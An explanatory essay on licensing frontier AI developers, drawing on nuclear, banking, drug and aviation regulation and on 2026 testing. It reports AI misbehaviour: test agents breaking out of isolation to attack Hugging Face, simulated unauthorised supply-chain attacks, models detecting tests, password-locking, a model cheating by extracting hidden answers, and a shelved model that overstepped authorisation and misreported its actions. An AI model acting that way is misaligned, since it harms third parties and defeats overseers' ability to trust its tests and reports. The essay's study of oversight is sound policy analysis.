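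But licensing is not the main reason reactors are expensive. The company behind two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a combined licence in 2008, received it in 2012 and began operating them commercially in 2023 and 2024. The project cost more than $30bn, over twice the original estimate. Most of the overrun came during construction, as builders struggled with a new design and its supplier, Westinghouse, went bankrupt. Licensing added to these problems because the company sometimes needed further approval to change the design during construction.

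Reforms since 2024 have aimed to speed up the NRC. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 lowered fees for developers of advanced reactors and told the commission to avoid unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear power. In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 called for decisions on new reactors within 18 months. It also directed a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026), with final rules due by November 2026.

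The NRC has already finished the third reform, new rules called Part 53. The existing rules suited large reactors cooled by ordinary water, and many newer designs did not fit them. In 2019 Congress told the commission to fix this, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). Under Part 53, a developer can justify its safety measures with an analysis of its own reactor's risks, without seeking exemptions from rules written for another technology. The new route is optional and took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. The commission also proposed to let applicants rely on some earlier approvals and tests by the energy and defence departments.

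Nuclear Engineering International reports that NRC officials expect Part 53 to cut reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of an application, though the route has barely opened. The new rules could reduce both kinds of error if they let staff skip irrelevant questions and concentrate on real dangers. A deadline alone cannot do that, because staff who still do not understand a design after 18 months must either approve it on weaker evidence or refuse a reactor that may be safe.

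### Banks: permission that never stops

A bank charter is an entity licence, so most of the regulator's work comes after approval. The founders apply either to a federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or to a state regulator. In practice they also need deposit insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). They submit a business plan, show where the money will come from and name their directors and managers. The regulators investigate those people's finances and past conduct. The federal agencies aim to decide within about four months of receiving a complete application. After approval, the founders of a national bank normally have a year to raise their capital and 18 months to open.

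Capital is the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to. The minimum depends partly on what the bank owns. Suppose a bank has $100m of business loans, which count in full, and $100m of American government bonds, which count as risk-free. The basic requirement of 4.5% applies only to the loans and comes to $4.5m. A second rule requires 4% of all assets regardless of risk, so the bank needs at least $8m.

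Examiners inspect most banks every 12 to 18 months and watch the largest continuously. Regulators can order a bank to stop a risky practice, raise more capital or remove a manager. If shareholders' money falls to 2% of assets, the law generally gives regulators 90 days to take over the bank or justify doing something else.

Supervision seems to make banks safer. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares similar banks in different Federal Reserve districts. Supervisors pay more attention to the largest banks in each district, so a bank that ranks among the largest in its district gets more attention than a similar bank elsewhere that does not. The banks that received more attention had less risky loans, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

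Silicon Valley Bank had a charter and continuous supervision when it failed in March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover fully, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble, and they took out $42bn in one day.

The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that its own supervisors had not appreciated how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew. When supervisors did find problems, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them. Michael Barr, who led the review, said that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action" (Zahn, 2023, *Federal Reserve says it 'failed'*).

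KQED reports that the review also blamed 2019 changes that spared all but the biggest banks from the strictest scrutiny. Barr's predecessor had overseen those changes, and Barr wanted tougher rules, so this part of the review deserves some caution. Its criticism of the supervisors is more convincing because the Federal Reserve was admitting its own mistakes.

Regulators may also have kept useful banks from opening. Adams and Gramlich (2016), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, counted more than 100 new American banks a year from 1990 to 2008, but only seven in total from 2009 to 2013. The FDIC extended its closer supervision of new banks from three years to seven in 2009, and Congress passed a major banking law in 2010. Extremely low interest rates also made it hard for new banks to earn money from lending. Adams and Gramlich estimated that at least three-quarters of the decline would have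 happened without any change in regulation. The rest could still be dozens of banks a year.

### What a regulator needs in order to judge

These systems work best under four conditions, though none of the industries meets all of them perfectly. (A later section asks whether AI does.)

The regulator has to be able to measure the outcome it cares about, or something closely related. A cancer trial can measure how many patients survive. A bank's capital is a less direct measure of its safety. Silicon Valley Bank met its capital requirements shortly before it failed, partly because accounting rules let it exclude most of its bond losses from the calculation.

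The product also has to stay much the same after the test. A pill in a pharmacy contains the same chemical as the pill in the trial. The 737 MAX, by contrast, was the twelfth variant of a plane that the FAA had first certified in 1967, and the agency reviewed it mainly as a set of changes to an existing design. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover adding new technology to an old model. Requiring a full review of every change would avoid this problem, but it would discourage manufacturers from making small improvements.

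Accident data let a regulator correct its mistakes. Aviation has millions of flights a year, and a defect that causes a minor incident on one plane can lead to repairs on hundreds before anyone dies. Reactors provide far less data. If they ran for a combined 4,000 years without a certain kind of accident, regulators could be 95% confident only that its rate was below about one in 1,300 per reactor per year. Regulators want the worst accidents to be much rarer than that, so they must rely on engineering analysis that experience cannot fully check. Drug regulators partly solve this problem with experiments that limit any harm to a limited number of volunteers.

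The last condition is that the regulator has enough expertise of its own to disagree with the applicant. The FDA's statisticians can reanalyse a trial and reach a different conclusion from the company's. The FAA had skilled engineers too, but it had delegated so much of the MAX's certification to Boeing that they did not see some of the information they needed. The regulator also has to be willing to act. Federal Reserve supervisors had identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank and had the power to make it fix them, but many were still unresolved when the bank failed.

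## What would an AI developer need a licence to do?

A drug company may make and study a new compound in its laboratory without the FDA's permission, but it needs permission to give the compound to patients. A power company needs permission before it starts building a reactor. People who want AI developers to be licensed disagree about which of these patterns to follow, which developers to include, and what those developers should have to prove.

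### From a law journal to the Senate

Andrew Tutt suggested a regulator modelled on the FDA in his 2017 law journal article "An FDA for Algorithms". In April 2023 Jason Matheny, chief executive of the research organisation RAND, told a US Senate committee that the country needed a licensing regime. He wanted developers to guarantee the security of powerful models before deploying them. The next month Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told senators that his company supported licensing requirements with risk assessments before deployment.

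Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that September. To get a licence, a developer would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting incidents. The regulator could audit any company that applied. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) lists these early proposals and adds a far more detailed one based on how the FAA certifies aircraft.

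Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues explained when a licence might be justified in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). The group included academics and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every contributor endorsed every claim. They thought frontier models were hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably stop misuse, and models spread quickly. In February 2023, for example, Meta offered researchers the weights of its LLaMA model on certain terms. Within a week, people had broken those terms by posting the weights online.

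Anderljung and colleagues reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and milder rules look inadequate. They thought that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the danger justified. In their view, governments should first develop safety standards and require developers to disclose information, and could then give a regulator power to punish breaches. They also warned that rules written too early might be hard to change, and that a regulator without enough experts would be vulnerable to capture.

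### The firm, the model or the data centre

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework would license companies, whereas Salvador would have the regulator approve each model. A developer with poor security or a habit of hiding incidents will probably have the same problems with its next model, which is a reason to license the company. But a good company can still produce a dangerous model by accident, so a regulator worried about both risks would need to examine the company and each of its models.

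The law could also require a licence for the data centre. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) gives the example of Microsoft, which supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained ChatGPT. Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it. Large data centres are expensive and hard to hide, so licensing them would give the regulator a second way to find out about a training run. In *AI Regulation*, Avin's flowchart of a possible licensing system, the company that supplies the computing power checks its customers and turns away developers under sanctions.

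The American version of *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes separate licences for developers, data centres and applications.

| Licence | Who needs it | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of models that use more than 10^25 FLOP | A plan to manage risks, including how to shut the model down |
| Compute | Data centres and cloud companies that can perform more than 10^17 FLOP a second | Tracking of hardware and checks on customers |
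| Application | Developers who build products on a licensed model | A declaration of the product's purpose and sector |

The compute licence would reach much smaller operations than the training licence. A data centre at the limit of 10^17 operations per second would need more than three years at full speed to perform 10^25 operations. About 100 of the leading AI chips of 2023 would exceed the limit. The low limit would make it harder for a developer to avoid notice by spreading a training run across many small sites, but many data centre owners who could not train a frontier model by themselves would also need a licence.

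The application licence would reach further still, because every business building on a licensed model would have to apply, though approval would be automatic for products much like those already licensed. ControlAI wants this licence partly to stop a developer from getting approval for one narrow use and then selling a dangerous general-purpose model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that rules on the uses of AI can be as burdensome as rules on models, because the cost of complying deters customers. If the main danger is a catastrophe caused by a few very capable models, the application licence would add a lot of paperwork and little protection.

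ControlAI would also ban all developers from building an AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, and from using AI systems to improve or develop other AI systems. The second ban would affect ordinary work, since developers already use their models to write software for building new ones.

### Training, internal use or release

A licence required only for release would be the simplest to run, because the regulator would have a finished model to examine. Dartmouth's Rockefeller Center (2026) published a proposal for a federal agency that would regulate the deployment of AI but not its development. Only systems in the highest-impact group would have to pass a review before deployment, while those in lower groups would face audits or transparency rules.

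Anderljung and colleagues argued that requiring a licence only at release might be too late. Thieves can steal a model, or an employee can leak it, before the developer releases it. Developers also use models internally and give them to paid testers, so a model can affect the world while it is officially still in development. Some developers may never release their best model, and might instead use it to invent products to sell.

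Other laws already regulate dangerous research for similar reasons. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before test flights. American laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, follow handling rules and accept inspections.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated. A licence required only for releasing a model would have come too late, because the agents did the damage during testing.

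A badly designed training licence might have missed it too. Suppose one licence covers a model until training ends, and another covers it once staff start to use it in their work. The developer must test the model between those points to produce evidence for the second licence, so the law cannot require that licence before the tests. The training licence therefore has to specify how the developer will contain the model during tests.

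A licence would not necessarily have prevented the break-in. An official reading OpenAI's plans beforehand might have found the weakness in its isolation, or might have missed it as OpenAI did. The incident supports having rules on testing more than it supports licensing, because an inspector enforcing a rule on containment could have looked for the same weakness.

Several proposals from 2026 would let the government act before a model is released without requiring permission for every release. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let the government ask a court to halt a model's development, its use inside the company or its use by customers if the developer's precautions failed to prevent a serious threat.

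Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published principles for legislation in late November. He wants developers to assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could follow a defined procedure to block training, internal use or release. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a commentary hostile to the plan, government agencies would carry out mandatory tests or license private organisations to do so, which means the licence would go to the tester rather than the developer.

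A licence to release a model can also influence how it is trained, even if training needs no separate approval. Smith notes that the regulator could refuse to let a developer release a model unless it had trained the model safely. The developer would then take care during training to protect its chance of selling the model. But the rule would not influence a developer that never meant to release its model, and it could not undo the theft of a model.

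### What brings a developer under the rules

Most proposals use a compute threshold. Salvador prefers one because computation is strongly correlated with risk, easy to measure, and predictable before training starts. He would require approval for any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. No model had reached that threshold when he wrote in 2024. ControlAI's threshold is lower, at 10^25 FLOP.

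Any fixed computation threshold gets out of date as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation. Gopher, one of the best models of 2021, had 280 billion parameters, and by late 2023 a model with only 7 billion outperformed it. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^25 in about two years, so an equally dangerous model would fall below a 10^26 threshold. Lowering the threshold to keep up would mean regulating more and more developers.

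To reduce this problem, Salvador would let the regulator include smaller models with unusual designs, though that makes the rule less predictable for developers. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the American government has long published the technical thresholds for its export controls, such as encryption strength, while keeping its assessment methods secret. She thinks AI developers should likewise be able to tell beforehand whether the government will review their models.

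A threshold based on what a model can do would match the danger more closely. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with a threshold based on computation, then refining it as researchers learned which models had dangerous abilities. But a capability threshold works better for internal use or release than for training, because before training the regulator would have to rely on forecasts of what the model will be able to do.

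In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a threshold based partly on money. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the rules would cover developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500m a year from AI or spend more than $1bn a year on AI research. Auditors can check these figures in a company's accounts, and small companies would be exempt. But a start-up that spent $900m a year on research and had few customers would also be exempt, even if it had the most dangerous model in the world.

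### What an applicant would have to show

Anderljung and colleagues argue that a risk assessment should cover what dangerous things the model can do and how reliably it does what its developer or user intends. An ability counts as dangerous only if it makes harm significantly more likely than it would be without the model. A model that repeats weapon instructions anyone can already find in a library adds little risk. They add that outside experts should check the assessment, and that the result should determine how the developer may deploy the model.

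| Finding | What the developer may do |
|---|---|
| No severe risk, even if people improve the model later | Release it without special restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but considerable uncertainty | Release it with close monitoring and limits on who receives the weights, perhaps for 12 months |
| Severe risk in some uses | Release it with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers or a ban on some uses |
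| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably prevent | Keep it from release, protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

To make a decision, the regulator needs to say what counts as enough evidence. Salvador copies the FAA's practice of agreeing on a list of requirements for each aircraft before testing it. For example, the FAA requires the power supply for emergency lights to last at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing, which anyone can check with a stopwatch. An AI developer and its regulator would likewise agree on a list of requirements, and a test for each, while the model was in training.

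Salvador wants every requirement to be specific and the whole list to be comprehensive. These aims conflict when nobody knows all the ways a product can fail. A model might pass every test on a precise list and still be dangerous in a way the list left out. Broad principles would cover more dangers but leave the developer unsure how to satisfy them. Salvador accepts that the first lists may have to rely more on principles.

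Another approach is to require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer chooses the argument and the regulator looks for flaws in it, so officials need enough expertise to recognise a bad argument but do not have to think of every danger themselves. ControlAI would prohibit developing or deploying an AI system without a robust safety case for its dangerous abilities. A safety case made before training has to rest mostly on security, containment and a promise to stop if something unexpected happens.

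Nearly all the proposals include security, which is easier to inspect than a model's behaviour. More generally, Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain both development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. (How far tests can establish that a model itself is safe is the subject of the next section.)

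Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, doubts in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that a single licensing body could understand all the risks of such a general technology. He also thinks the body would have too much power. His objection is strong against a broad licence, such as one based on Salvador's list, which would deal with bias and misinformation as well as catastrophes. It is weaker against a licence limited to a few dangers, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, although even those require several kinds of expertise.

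Ball saw a different problem when the American government began to restrict particular models in June 2026. He wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the officials, knew what a developer had to do to get permission. He predicted that the government would refuse every request until it had a standard.

### Reports, new evidence and suspension

A regulator's knowledge of a model soon becomes outdated, because users find new ways to get results from it and developers connect it to new tools. Anderljung and colleagues would therefore require a new risk assessment whenever important information emerged after release. Smith suggests that developers monitor what customers ask a model and what it answers, which is possible only if the model runs on computers that the developer controls.

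ARI is particularly worried that AI systems will speed up AI research until safety standards can no longer keep up. It would require developers to file confidential quarterly reports on how much of their research they had automated and how well people were supervising it. Developers would also have to report any material change within four business days. These reports would give officials information about work inside the company, which a release licence does not.

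If a model proved dangerous, the regulator could suspend the licence or order the developer to withdraw the model. The penalties are harsher in the international version of ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, under which a developer that produced a banned capability could lose its licences, have its AI systems deleted and face prosecution.

A regulator that can only force a recall has less control than one that must approve a release, because the developer can keep selling until officials have built their case, as the makers of ephedrine supplements did for about a decade. Salvador therefore goes too far in arguing that the power to force a recall also gives a regulator control over release in practice, effectively making it an approval regulator.

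### An invented developer applies

Suppose a developer called Larkfield wants to train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, under a law that requires separate licences for training, internal use and release. Its 100,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so training will take about 12 weeks. The law, the company and the figures are invented, but most of the steps come from the proposals above.

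| Licence | What Larkfield submits | Possible reasons for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's design and data, the planned computation, forecasts of its abilities, and plans for security and for containing it during tests | Weak security, an unconvincing forecast, or a test environment from which the model could reach the internet |
| Internal use | Test results, a list of the staff and systems that will have access, and plans for monitoring the model and shutting it down | Signs that the model evades controls, or access to systems where it could do damage unnoticed |
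| Release | A safety case, an independent testers' report, a record of incidents and a description of the safeguards | A severe risk that the safeguards do not reliably prevent |

The regulator takes eight weeks to decide on the training application. It refuses at first because Larkfield's security would stop ordinary criminals but not a foreign intelligence service, and the forecasts suggest such a service would want to steal the model. Larkfield moves the training run to a more secure data centre within the eight weeks and gets its licence. It must test saved copies of the model during training and report the results. It may test the model's hacking ability only on machines with no outside connection, and only after an independent team has tried to break out of them.

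Halfway through training, the model scores 52% on a test of hacking ability, above the 30% to 40% that Larkfield had forecast. The regulator pauses the run for two weeks while Larkfield revises its forecast and strengthens its security. If the chips cost $2 an hour each, leaving them idle costs about $67m.

That gives developers a good reason to forecast carefully, as Salvador intended, but also a reason to submit a range so wide that the result is almost certain to fall within it. The regulator would have to reject a forecast of "between 10% and 90%" unless the design was so new that nobody could give a narrower one.

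Testing the finished model takes six weeks, during which the conditions of the training licence still apply. Larkfield then asks to let 2,000 engineers use the model as an agent that writes and runs software, including the software for training the next model. After three weeks, the regulator grants part of the request. Engineers may use the agent on isolated machines, but a person must approve any change to the training software. The regulator refuses to let the agent edit the programs that monitor it, because it might disable them without anyone noticing.

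Larkfield asks to release the model both by selling access to it on Larkfield's own computers and by publishing the weights. The independent testers find that the model could help an attacker break into a company's network, but that the safeguards block nearly all attempts to use it that way. After six weeks, the regulator allows paid access, but Larkfield must check the identity of customers who want the security features and may serve only 10,000 customers for the first month. The regulator refuses permission to publish the weights, because users could remove the safeguards from their copies and nobody could recall those copies.

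Larkfield delivers the model to its first customers 37 weeks after applying. Without licences or a pause, it would have taken 18 weeks, with 12 for training and six for testing. Larkfield could shorten the 19-week delay by finishing the model's design during the first review and preparing its release application during training. Developers sometimes accept shorter delays voluntarily. According to Hot Air, Amodei said in November 2026 that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But a rival in a country that doesn't require licences could use all 19 weeks to catch up.

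Three months after release, a customer finds a way around the safeguards. Larkfield reports it within the 72 hours its licence allows, and the regulator suspends the security features until Larkfield fixes the problem. Other customers keep their access. Larkfield later retrains the model to write better French, and the change goes through automatically because tests find no new dangerous abilities. A second update makes the model much better at finding flaws in software, so Larkfield has to apply for a new release licence.

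## Can a regulator tell whether an AI system is safe enough?

In the invented case of Larkfield, the regulator could act on every test result. Tests of real AI models often leave much more doubt. Customers may trust a model too much if the regulator licenses it on weak evidence, but a regulator that waits for strong evidence may never license anything.

### What drug approval depends on

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell compared AI with medicines in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define "approval regulation" as a system in which the government requires a minimum of experiments and bases its permission at least partly on the results. They do not reject this for frontier AI, but they think simply copying drug approval would work badly because the product is hard to define, nobody can reliably estimate how likely the harms are, the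 harms may spread, and many parties are involved in building and using a model.

An AI model's abilities can change with the instructions, tools and memory it is given, whereas a drug is a fixed chemical that patients take at a stated dose for a named disease. The ARC-AGI-3 test, for example, is made up of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. A regulator that saw only the first result would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

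Drug regulators can also estimate many risks from long records of earlier drugs. *Certified Safe* notes that the FAA goes further, requiring the expected number of casualties from a commercial rocket launch's debris, blast and toxic gas to be no more than 0.0001. Nobody can similarly calculate the chance that an AI model will help a terrorist, because there is no comparable record.

A drug's side effects mostly stay with the patient, whereas an AI agent can break into the computers of a company that never used it. Responsibility for testing is also harder to assign when one company trains a model, another connects it to tools and a customer gives it careless instructions.

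Carpenter and Ezell do see an advantage in approval. A drug company earns most from its newest products, so it has reason to behave well towards the regulator that will judge the next one. *Certified Safe* argues that this applies to AI too, because rivals overtake each model within a year. Developers might still falsify results, and a test of a model is harder to observe than a test flight. The regulator could partly address these problems by secretly choosing a sample of the tests and repeating them itself.

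### How many trials are enough

An AI tester can run thousands of copies of a model at once, an advantage over drug companies, whose trials take years and need thousands of volunteers.

Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 10,000 uses. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The regulator needs enough trials that a model failing once in 10,000 uses would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

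(1 − 1/10,000)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 30,000.

The regulator needs about 47,000 trials to be equally confident if the model fails once during the test, and about 63,000 if the model fails twice.

Someone also has to notice the failures. A person who spent ten minutes checking each of 30,000 trials would need 5,000 hours, or nearly three working years. Another AI model could check them instead, but if it missed half of all failures, the regulator would need 60,000 trials with no failure reported.

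Whether one failure in 10,000 requests is rare enough depends on how much harm each failure does. A system that handles a million requests a day would fail about 100 times a day, which would be far too many if each failure leaked a customer's bank details.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use. If 1% of real uses are of a kind the testers never thought of, and the model fails in 5% of those, its overall failure rate is at least one in 2,000, five times the limit. It could still easily pass all 30,000 trials, and more trials of the same kinds would not reveal the problem.

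### Why tests differ from real use

The share of uses that testers did not foresee will probably grow after release, as customers connect a model to new tools or retrain it on their own data. The developer may also change the model. *Certified Safe* warns that a company could remove some of a model's safety training after approval to improve the model's performance, or quietly sell a different model from the one the regulator tested.

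A model may also behave differently because it detects a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during the test. Researchers have shown that a language model can be "password-locked", so that it performs like a weaker model until someone enters the password. A developer would have to password-lock a model deliberately, but a model can pick up signs of a test without anyone intending it.

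Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests as tests and always behaves well in them. Only one trial in ten is then evidence of how it behaves in real use, so 30,000 trials without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, no number of trials can establish its failure rate in real use.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran into this problem when it tested GPT-6 Astra before release. In simulations, the model carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install, in 29.2% of runs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. AISI cautioned that the model's awareness of the simulation might have affected some of this behaviour.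 The result could therefore be too high or too low, since a model might behave worse if it thinks nothing is real, or better if it thinks someone is watching.

OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. The company based the test on the Hugging Face break-in and gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the authorised target. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards and that Astra never did. Both results may be accurate, because the tests put the models in different situations. A developer may also have fixed the failure that caused a known incident without fixing similar ones. A regulator that relied on OpenAI's test alone would have thought Astra was clearly safer.

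Some models cheat on tests of ability. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's ability depended heavily on how METR treated attempts that involved cheating.

### Safety cases

Trials alone usually can't show that a dangerous failure is rare enough, so people who think approval can work want developers to supply an argument as well, called a safety case. It can combine several kinds of evidence, none of which would be enough by itself. Suppose a developer shows that its model attempts a forbidden action in fewer than one in 100 tasks, and that a separate monitor misses fewer than one in 100 attempts. If the two kinds of failure are independent, a forbidden action will get through in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks.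 The developer can support each claim with only about 300 trials without a failure, though it must stage forbidden attempts to test the monitor.

If the model misbehaves mainly when the monitor cannot see it, the two are not independent, and the true rate could be close to one in 100. The regulator has to look for such connections, and it needs to understand the system well to find them.

A regulator can also judge safety without exact probabilities. *Certified Safe* mentions a rule that requires the developer to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and in any case below a clearly unacceptable level. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that there would be fewer surprises after approval if developers dealt with the regulator at every stage of development.

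Under another proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), developers would first notify the government of large training runs, and might later have to make a case that each run was acceptably safe. The paper predicts little extra burden because developers already assess these risks. That seems optimistic, since developers would need to do more work to satisfy a sceptical regulator than to satisfy their own managers.

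British nuclear regulators formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and AISI has sketched some for AI, including one based on a model's inability to carry out cyberattacks. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, support the idea but think AI researchers have copied it badly. Researchers often write the safety case after the model is finished, and it then relies on testers having found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want developers to start the safety case when development begins and keep revising it until they withdraw the model. Otherwise it may become "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision already made.

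### What testers could measure in 2026

A developer that claims its model cannot do something dangerous needs a test hard enough to show the limit of the model's ability. In 2026, testers began to run out of such tests.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is judged by how long a skilled person takes. In January, only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's set took a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few failures from which to set an upper limit on the model's horizon. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated the horizon at 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with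 the tasks it then had.

The estimates also depend on uncertain measurements of how long people take. METR (2026) calculated in March that correcting for this might cut the strongest models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI models than the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours.

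METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that models' abilities are becoming harder to measure, even with the new tasks.

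Benchmarks can overstate ability too. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models at OpenAI and Google can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than forecasts based on benchmarks suggest. Real work is messier than tasks a computer can mark. A regulator that relied on the forecasts might restrict a model for fear of something the model could not do.

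AISI has had the same trouble with hacking tests. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were solving nearly all of the longest tasks in its standard set, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Such a result is still good evidence of danger, because the model can do at least that much. But to argue that its safeguards are strong enough, a developer would need to know how much more the model can do, and the test can't measure that.

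AISI also uses harder tests, in which a model attacks a simulated company network. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 it completed an attack on an industrial control system that no model had managed before. Ten attempts can show that an attack is possible, but they are too few to estimate precisely how often it would succeed. Three successes in 10 are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and a model that failed all ten times could still have a success rate of about 25%. AISI added that the results did not show how models would do against well-defended real systems.

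### A public tester without a veto

AISI's work shows that a public body can test frontier models and find problems their developers missed. But AISI cannot approve or ban a model, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains, and its early access depends on voluntary agreements. In September 2026 AISI said that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. The White House had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that a minister later said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

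Testing can also cause harm. In August AISI reported that agents in one of its own hacking tests had gone outside their task and acted against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It paused its riskiest tests, then restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By 1 October it could resume most of its testing. Closing off the internet makes a test safer but less like a real attack, so a licensing regulator would have to accept some danger to get realistic evidence.

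### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September because its own tests showed that the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved at finishing difficult tasks, and Jain said it was hard to get a model to persist without overstepping its limits.

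Imperfect tests can therefore support a refusal, partly because it takes much less evidence to show that one model is worse than another than to show that either is safe. OpenAI could compare the new model with its predecessor, and the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse in two safety evaluations. With rates like those AISI found for Astra and Sol, 29.2% and 6.3%, a hundred runs of each model would be enough to make chance a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

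A regulator could use the same comparison, but if the older model was too dangerous, a slightly safer one could still pass. OpenAI also set its own standard, and the reports do not say which two evaluations the model did worse on. A rejected licence applicant would be entitled to know the standard and which evaluations its model had failed.

### Which models to test, and how quickly

A regulator also has to decide which models to examine. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Such thresholds become outdated as developers learn to do more with less computation, and this may now be happening faster. METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It was confident that faster growth in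 training computation was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

At the rate assumed in the previous section, the computation needed for a given ability falls tenfold in about two years, or in about one year if progress doubled in speed, so a regulator would need to revise compute thresholds often. Thresholds also miss improvements that need no training, such as the change in set-up that raised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by 37 points. For these reasons, they are better for deciding who must submit test results than for deciding which models are dangerous.

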